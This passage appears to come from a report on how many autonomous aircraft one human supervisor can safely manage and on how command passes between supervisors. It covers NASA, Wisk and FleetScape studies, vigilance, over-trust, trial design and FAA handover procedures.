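ASSURE's review of about 100 earlier papers found no field studies of missions like those that companies plan, and very few measures of safety, such as collisions or lost aircraft. Most experiments used simulations without realistic aircraft control, and most participants had no drone certificate or other flying experience. Many researchers asked participants how hard they were working but did not record whether they prevented an accident. Participants often searched for targets or watched video, so the results may not apply to someone who diverts air taxis.

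### NASA Langley and the step from four to ten

NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology studied how many aircraft one person can supervise, as part of a NASA project on teamwork between people and automation. Aerospace America reports that they flew five small drones at once at Langley, through departures, looping routes and arrivals at a simulated vertiport complex, with each person monitoring only one drone. The researchers then used simulations to study people monitoring several aircraft, and asked the participants how the displays should present information.

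The researchers also showed participants still pictures of a display for ten vehicles. The participants thought that so much information would significantly reduce their attention. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem. The evidence does not quite support a limit that definite, because the participants were judging a still picture of a display for ten vehicles and had not tried to supervise ten. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, was more cautious and said that no single number applied to every kind of operation, because the safe number would depend on what the person had to do.

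A more recent study, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), did put people in charge of larger groups. It tested six professional drone pilots with up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the area as a three-dimensional model on a virtual table. They could watch the whole fleet, change a drone's route or take over one drone and fly it by hand.

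The pilots kept good situation awareness with five to ten drones. With more, their workload increased and they began to wait for alerts instead of following each drone. Their task was closer to an air taxi supervisor's job than pausing deliveries is, because they made decisions about individual aircraft. But they could also hand-fly, which would occupy much more of their attention than sending a diversion command. The study tested a new display with a small group of people, so its range should not be used as a general rule.

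### The Wisk and NASA simulation

In July 2026, Wisk and NASA described a simulation in which one supervisor managed three autonomous air taxis. Wisk proposes the same ratio for its first passenger flights, and none of the other projects used it. The simulation linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to an air traffic control simulator at NASA's nearby Ames Research Center.

The aircraft flew set routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, under the rules that airliners use in cloud. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, controllers handled them alongside conventional traffic, using existing procedures. The supervisors spoke directly to the controllers during routine flights and problems that Wisk and NASA had devised. This tested a part of the job that the Wing study had largely left out, and that is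 difficult because each air taxi can require its own radio conversation.

According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, the partners recorded response times, delays, situation awareness and mental workload. They measured workload with two questionnaires, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale. Neither AIN nor AVweb gives the number of supervisors who took part, their scores or how often they responded too late.

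Wisk and NASA worked under a non-reimbursable agreement, under which each paid its own costs. NASA's involvement makes the simulation more credible than a company demonstration, but Wisk still has a large interest in the outcome. Erick Corona, who leads the company's system and operations integration, called proof that one supervisor can safely manage several flights "paramount" to making air taxis affordable. Daleo (2026) covered the simulation in *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough*. The word "breakthrough" would be justified if the results showed that supervisors with three aircraft handled problems as reliably as supervisors with one. Until Wisk or NASA publishes such a comparison, the simulation shows that the partners can run a realistic test of three aircraft, but not how well the supervisors performed.

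### Whether the ratio is the right thing to regulate

According to Aptima's summary of her 2025 talk, Adams argues that communication affects workload and performance more than the number of aircraft does. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, who leads work for NASA's group on multi-aircraft flights, agrees that the ideal ratio is "more complex" than a count. She lists the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role among the things that matter (Aptima, 2026).

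The fan-out formula partly supports this argument. A better display shortens interaction time, and better automation lengthens neglect time. Either change lets one person manage more aircraft. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, the number of drones stayed at four, but the predicted fan-out varied with the planning aid. A regulator that fixed a ratio of three for every company would ignore these differences and give companies no reason to improve their displays.

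Adams's reasoning still suggests that the ratio matters a great deal for air taxis, at least until controllers and aircraft can exchange most messages automatically. If communication causes the workload, the effect of the ratio depends on how much communication each aircraft adds. A supervisor can pause a whole fleet of delivery drones with one command, but three air taxis in three control sectors may need separate clearances, and a supervisor can hold only one conversation at a time.

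The same distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Wing's pilots coped with 76 drones because they made few decisions about individual drones. The pilots in the *FleetScape* study, who could redirect or fly each drone, began to lose track of them above ten. A company that wants approval for a large ratio of aircraft to pilots should have to show which tasks grow with the fleet, and its evidence should cover days when many aircraft need separate decisions.

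Regulators could approve a number of aircraft per supervisor, together with the conditions that make it safe. For example, a company might give each supervisor five aircraft in good weather and two when storms are likely. A fixed maximum would still be useful because inspectors can check a number more easily than a supervisor's mental workload. A company under commercial pressure also cannot quietly reinterpret a fixed number.

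### Vigilance and over-trust

Fewer interactions do not always make a supervisor's job easier. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, tends to weaken when nothing happens for a long time. A supervisor may also over-trust the automation, seeing what it is doing but accepting it without enough checking. Either problem can delay a response even when the supervisor has plenty of free time.

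The pilots in the Wing study probably missed the weather reports because of poor vigilance. Their measured workload was never close to overload, and at times it fell into the range the researchers class as underload. On average, the pilots rated their workload in the 76-drone session slightly below the underload threshold. They were mostly looking at the right display for crewed aircraft, but a changed line of text on another display was easy to miss. An audible alert might have helped more than a smaller fleet.

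Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) reports that the NASA-sponsored group is looking for the smallest team that can oversee a fleet without having too much or too little to do. Adding a few aircraft might keep a bored supervisor alert, but it is risky because they also add work during an emergency. A company could instead keep supervisors engaged with short practice problems during quiet periods, as long as nobody could confuse practice with a real alert.

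Over-trust is harder to recognise because relying on good automation is usually sensible. Suppose the software chooses the wrong alternate airport once in every 1,000 diversions, and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each choice. Finding one mistake would take more than five and a half hours of checking. After several hundred correct choices, many people would start approving them at a glance, and their record would still look excellent until the software made a mistake.

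The Cummings and Mitchell experiment shows that being able to veto an automated action does not guarantee that a supervisor will pay attention. In the most automated version of its planning aid, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This resembles the air taxi concept in which the aircraft starts an emergency procedure and the supervisor may override it. The veto arrangement reduced the time participants spent on each drone, but they still overlooked problems elsewhere, and the predicted fan-out was 36% lower than it would have been without waiting.

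Another version of the aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Some participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the harder session, people with this aid could not effectively control even their four drones. A display meant to help can therefore reduce safety if it leads a supervisor to keep improving the next hour's plan while an aircraft needs help now.

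Automation also makes it harder to return to an aircraft that has been flying well without help. Xu and colleagues describe the *out-of-the-loop* problem, in which a person who has been less involved takes longer to step in. The supervisor must first work out where the aircraft is, what it has already tried and what it will do next. A person supervising several aircraft may have to reorient in this way each time they switch from one to another. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation separately, because their software recorded when a person selected an aircraft but not when they understood its situation.

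### Rare emergencies with passengers aboard

None of these studies shows how often a supervisor would save several air taxis carrying people if they were all in trouble at the same time. The Wing pilots faced one weather change that affected the whole fleet, and the Langley and *FleetScape* studies used small drones. Wisk and NASA included contingencies with air taxis, but AIN and AVweb do not report whether two aircraft had serious emergencies at once. Supervisors in a laboratory also know that no lives are at risk, even if simulated passengers call for help.

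Small experiments also cannot show that failures are rare. If six pilots each face one emergency and all six cope, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%, because at that rate six successes in a row would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Researchers would need about 300 emergencies without a failure to show with similar confidence that supervisors fail in fewer than 1% of emergencies.

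In a convincing trial, 100 supervisors could each work 30 full shifts in a realistic simulator. Most shifts would be uneventful, but each supervisor would face three serious emergencies on unpredictable days, for a total of 300. Some emergencies would involve one aircraft, while others would combine problems, such as a storm that closes two vertiports just as a network begins to fail. Professional controllers would answer the radio, and actors would play frightened or sick passengers.

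The researchers would assign supervisors at random to one, three, five or eight aircraft and compare how often a suitable command reached each aircraft before it was too late. Workload scores would help explain the failures, but a supervisor who felt calm and missed the diversion would still have failed. Each ratio would need about 300 emergencies to meet the 1% standard, so the researchers would need four groups of 100 supervisors. A body without a financial interest in larger ratios should run the trial and publish every result.

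Four such groups would work 12,000 shifts, which would be very expensive. Computer simulation could reduce the cost by testing far more combinations of events than people could face. Aptima describes a NASA-sponsored effort to simulate when people need to intervene, running each scenario thousands of times. Such a model would still need realistic figures for how quickly tired or distracted people notice problems, which a smaller human trial could provide.

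The group supervising one aircraft each would be essential for comparison, even though that ratio has no commercial appeal. If this group and the group supervising three each both missed about 5% of emergencies, giving each person fewer aircraft would do little to prevent misses, and the company should improve the alerts or the automation. If the first group missed 5% and the second missed 15%, the additional aircraft would be the likely cause.

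## How responsibility passes between supervisors in a team

Most experiments on attention limits give one person a fixed group of aircraft. A real control room would have several supervisors, who would pass aircraft to one another at the end of a shift, at a regional boundary, or when one of them had too much to do. When m people share N aircraft, it may not be obvious who commands a particular aircraft at a given moment.

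### Three ways to divide the fleet

The simplest arrangement is fixed assignment, in which each aircraft has one named supervisor, who is responsible for it from take-off to landing. An aircraft is left with nobody in charge if its supervisor falls ill or goes home before a successor has accepted it, and it has two people in charge if someone else, such as a shift manager, sends it a command without telling the supervisor.

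Fixed assignment is also inefficient. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, write that the company would have to find flights that begin and end within one person's shift. If those flights were far apart, the pilot would have to follow weather and traffic in several regions. The researchers therefore assumed that each remote pilot would handle one phase of flight within a limited area: on the ground, near an airport, or en route. A flight between two airports could then be handed over four times. If a company made 100 such flights a day and one handover in 1,000 went wrong, it would have a failed handover every two and a half days.

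In a shared pool, whichever supervisor is free takes the next event. That person is responsible while dealing with it, but between events nobody is, unless the company names someone. An alert may appear on five screens while each supervisor assumes that a colleague has taken it. Two supervisors may also answer it at once and send the aircraft to different places. Software can prevent such conflicts by locking each event to the first person who accepts it. An aircraft that is in trouble but has raised no alert is harder to protect, because nobody is assigned to watch it. A pool is also hard to reconcile with the international standard that each aircraft must have exactly one remote pilot in command.

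Adding people does not necessarily make an operation safer. At a July 2025 meeting of NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations where roles were less well defined (according to Aptima's summary of the meeting).

In the third arrangement, a specialist takes over aircraft in trouble. NASA's Langley Research Center has adopted a version of this for its small drones, passing "unhealthy" aircraft between operators so that one person can concentrate on the problem. The original supervisor should remain responsible until the specialist accepts the aircraft. However, the supervisor may stop watching as soon as help is on the way, or keep sending commands after the specialist has started work. The specialist may also be too busy to take a second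 aircraft if it develops a fault.

### NASA's tabletop study

Wolter and Davikoff drew their findings from a tabletop study, a structured discussion of imagined flights, which NASA held online over eight days in May 2022. *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report* (Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie, 2023) gives the full account. The 13 participants were three commercial pilots, three military remote pilots, one dispatcher and six retired air traffic controllers. They discussed 25 scenarios involving regional cargo aircraft. The pilots and dispatcher gave their ideas first, the controllers then criticised and improved them, and everyone met on the last day. The researchers had written only two scenarios about handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all 25.

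In one scenario, a pilot has three aircraft heading for different places when one of them meets a developing storm. The pilot has to reroute it and agree the new plan with controllers while watching the other two. If this is too much, the pilot must decide which aircraft to hand over to another supervisor.

Most of the pilots initially wanted to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over the healthy ones, the opposite of Langley's approach, reasoning that a healthy aircraft takes less time to explain. They made an exception for busy airspace, where even a healthy aircraft needs constant attention and may be harder to hand over than a troubled one cruising far from any airport. Either approach can be right, depending on how long the problem will last. A supervisor with five minutes to land an aircraft should not spend three of them describing it to someone else, but if a fault will need watching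 for an hour, there is time to brief a specialist.

The participants also identified problems with the handover itself. It adds work just when the pilot has too much, spoken briefings can leave things out, and a colleague in another building may need longer to understand the flight. They recommended several practices:

- Seat pilots who work in the same region together, so that they already know its weather and traffic.
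- Make planned handovers at fixed, quiet points, such as after a controller tells the aircraft to change radio frequency but before the pilot calls the next controller.
- Let software fill in the handover checklist, but have the pilot verify every item.
- Keep running notes on each flight, which would also help if a pilot suddenly became ill.
- Use a workload score to find colleagues with spare capacity, and let them review the flight before accepting it.

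The two accounts of the study differ on whether to keep spare pilots on standby. Wolter and colleagues report that the pilots considered it good practice, whereas the shorter paper says the idea was not well supported because it uses staff inefficiently. This objection is about efficiency and does not show that standby pilots would be less safe.

Nobody in the study carried out or timed a handover, so its results are informed opinions. The researchers had also asked participants to look for ways to make multi-aircraft flights work. Wolter and Davikoff conclude that the results support such flights as a "viable path" to full autonomy, but the opinions of 13 people can't establish that. The recommended practices are still useful, because most of them require few resources and several come from procedures that controllers and military crews already use.

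### A handover step by step

The study's suggestions can be combined into a sequence of five steps:

1. **Request.** The supervisor names the aircraft and asks a colleague to take it, or lets software suggest someone.
2. **Briefing.** The supervisor explains the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic. For an air taxi, the briefing should also cover its remaining energy and any problem with the passengers.
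3. **Acceptance.** The colleague asks questions, then agrees to take the aircraft or refuses it.
4. **Transfer of the command link.** The ground system switches the link so that only the colleague's station can send commands. It must first verify that this person is entitled to control the aircraft, a difficulty that Chris Lyman of the US Army raised at the July 2025 meeting.
5. **Confirmation.** The aircraft acknowledges the new station, the colleague says "I have command", and both screens show the new supervisor's name and the time.

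Legal responsibility should pass when the colleague confirms the handover. If it passed at acceptance, the colleague would be responsible for an aircraft that only the first supervisor could command. If it passed with the link, a wrong click could make someone responsible for an aircraft they did not know they had. Waiting for confirmation leaves the first supervisor responsible for a few seconds for an aircraft they cannot control. The system can limit this gap by returning the link if no confirmation arrives within, say, ten seconds.

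Some pilots in the tabletop study suggested a similar signal, called "push-to-pass" or "shake-to-take", in which the incoming pilot would say they were taking control and also give a visible sign. The participants did not reach a consensus on when legal responsibility should move. For shift changes, pilots suggested passing the controls first and full responsibility later, so that the outgoing pilot could watch the incoming pilot settle in. This could work for two people at neighbouring desks, as long as the outgoing pilot can take the aircraft back at once.

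They also disagreed about who should sign the release before departure. If the first pilot signs for the whole flight, that pilot may be responsible for an aircraft a colleague is now handling. If everyone signs before departure, some must sign before their shifts begin. Requiring a new signature at each handover could delay the handover. Signing at each handover still seems best if the spoken confirmation, recorded with the time, counts as the signature.

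US law may not allow one supervisor to hand over command to another during a flight. Section 135.109(b), which covers air taxi firms and other small commercial carriers, requires the designated pilot in command to remain in command for the whole flight. A company that wanted to change commanders in the air would therefore need an exemption or a different rule.

A lost link complicates handing over an aircraft because the link cannot be transferred while it is down. Pilots in the study said that losing a link might reduce their work at first, since they could do little for that aircraft, but that several links returning together could overload them. A pilot might therefore want to hand an aircraft to a colleague before its link returned. The colleague could take over the telephone calls to controllers, and both pilots would need to record that responsibility had moved. The network would also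 have to reconnect the aircraft to the colleague's station. If it reconnected to the first pilot's station, the colleague would be responsible for an aircraft they could not command.

### Responsible but not yet informed

Even after a perfect handover, the new supervisor is responsible for a time without fully understanding the situation. Suppose the new supervisor confirms command after a one-minute briefing and needs another two minutes to study the route, weather and alternates. If the aircraft prompts for a decision during those two minutes, the new supervisor has the authority to make it but may not know why the previous supervisor chose the route.

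In a planned handover, the new supervisor can watch the flight beforehand, and the old one can stay for a few minutes afterwards. Neither may be possible when a supervisor hands over aircraft because of an emergency, so it would be unfair to judge the new supervisor as if they had followed the flight from the start. The new supervisor should answer for accepting an aircraft they had no time to supervise and for what they did with the information they had. The old supervisor should answer for anything important they left out of the briefing.

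### How air traffic controllers change places

Air traffic controllers routinely hand over their work under a written procedure. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) covers how one controller relieves another at a position, which is a desk and the traffic or airspace it handles. The relieving controller first studies the position, then receives a spoken briefing and asks questions. Responsibility passes when the relieving controller states or otherwise indicates that they have assumed it. The outgoing controller then releases the position, notes the time, and watches long enough to see whether the relieving controller needs help.

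Preparation can begin even earlier, before a controller is assigned a position. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes sensing the mood of the radar room by noticing whether colleagues are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens. Supervisors working from separate buildings would not see these cues.

The FAA changed the handover procedure in 2011 after several losses of communication with aircraft, according to its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011). In another change, described in its *Explanation of Changes*, the FAA told controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing. The FAA's parallel rule for flight service specialists, who brief pilots and handle flight plans, makes the outgoing and incoming specialists equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing. This gives the incoming specialist a reason to ask questions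 and the outgoing one a reason not to rush.

Supervisors of autonomous aircraft could hand over responsibility as air traffic controllers do, by stating the transfer aloud, recording the time and sharing the duty to brief properly. But a controller usually hands over the whole position and then has nothing else to do, whereas a supervisor in an emergency would hand over some aircraft while still looking after another. The aircraft a controller hands over also normally have pilots, who can ask questions if the new controller is slow to understand.

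### An emergency on one aircraft, then a storm

Suppose five supervisors have three air taxis each. One supervisor gets a warning that a battery is overheating in one of her aircraft, so she gives her two healthy aircraft to two colleagues. Assume that briefing a colleague takes one minute for a healthy aircraft and three for a troubled one.

The two briefings use four minutes of staff time, because each occupies two people for a minute. Each colleague now has four aircraft instead of three. The supervisor spends two minutes talking about healthy aircraft while the battery gets hotter, which is a good reason to order the landing before the first briefing. Taking her aircraft back afterwards would require two more briefings, so it may be better to leave them with her colleagues until they land.

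If the supervisor gave the troubled aircraft to a standby specialist, the one briefing would take six minutes of staff time and nobody else would receive extra aircraft. Without a specialist, a colleague would have to give away three of their own aircraft before taking it. The four briefings would take 12 minutes of staff time, so she should keep the aircraft herself.

Suppose a storm forces all 15 aircraft to divert. Participants in the NASA study recommended that a pilot handle only one aircraft during a diversion, although some would accept five to ten in normal cruise. By that standard, each supervisor has two aircraft too many, so the team needs to hand over ten aircraft but has nobody free to take them.

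Handing aircraft from one supervisor to another would make the delay worse. If each of the 15 diversions takes two minutes of work, five people can finish them all in six minutes. Ten one-minute briefings would add 20 minutes of staff time, because each occupies two people, and the team would then need ten minutes to finish. A shared pool would not help because everyone is already busy, and a single specialist could take only one of the 15 aircraft.

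Ordinary handovers are easier when each supervisor's aircraft are all in one region. But Wolter and colleagues note that in a storm, one supervisor then has to file new flight plans for all of those aircraft. The company therefore has to act before the storm arrives, by delaying departures or calling in more staff. The dispatcher in the study suggested using forecasts to identify good handover points early.

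Once every supervisor is busy, the company should stop handovers unless a supervisor cannot continue. Colleagues can still share tasks without transferring command. The study's participants suggested that dispatchers, area supervisors or communications staff could help temporarily. For example, one of them could call the controllers about all 15 aircraft while the supervisors kept command of the aircraft they already knew.

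### What NASA's working group has produced

NASA's Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations (RAM-AO) Working Group, formerly the m:N Working Group, brings together companies, regulators and researchers. Commercial UAV News reports that it no longer focuses only on the ratio of people to aircraft.

By July 2025, the group had published white papers on airspace and on the selection, roles and training of small-drone staff. At that month's meeting, members observed that earlier work had dealt mainly with the relationship between people and aircraft, and less with how people should work together. They set up a subgroup on remote crews to study how teams should divide tasks and hand aircraft over. The subgroup planned a white paper for companies and manufacturers that would discuss rules such as section 135.109(b) and offer options rather than recommendations. In February 2026, ahead of the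 group's March meeting, Military & Aerospace Electronics described the subgroup as still working on best practices in these areas.

Another subgroup expands the ratio to m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, the events that need a person. Its simulations of these events could also show whether a team has enough spare people to handle a storm.

Andy Lacher of NASA told the July meeting that someone must state clearly who is accountable to whom, and for what. He distinguished explicit accountability, which laws or regulations define along with the consequences, from implicit accountability, which people infer from procedures and training. In a team, the supervisor named on the screen could have explicit accountability, while a colleague who has agreed to "keep an eye on" an aircraft might have only the implicit kind. After an accident, the two might remember that agreement differently, which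 is a strong reason to record every handover.

Members also proposed studying how many times command of a flight may be transferred and how long a person must hold it before passing it on. One discussion group wanted safety limits to ensure that an aircraft always has a pilot in command, while another group at the same meeting asked whether every flight needs one.
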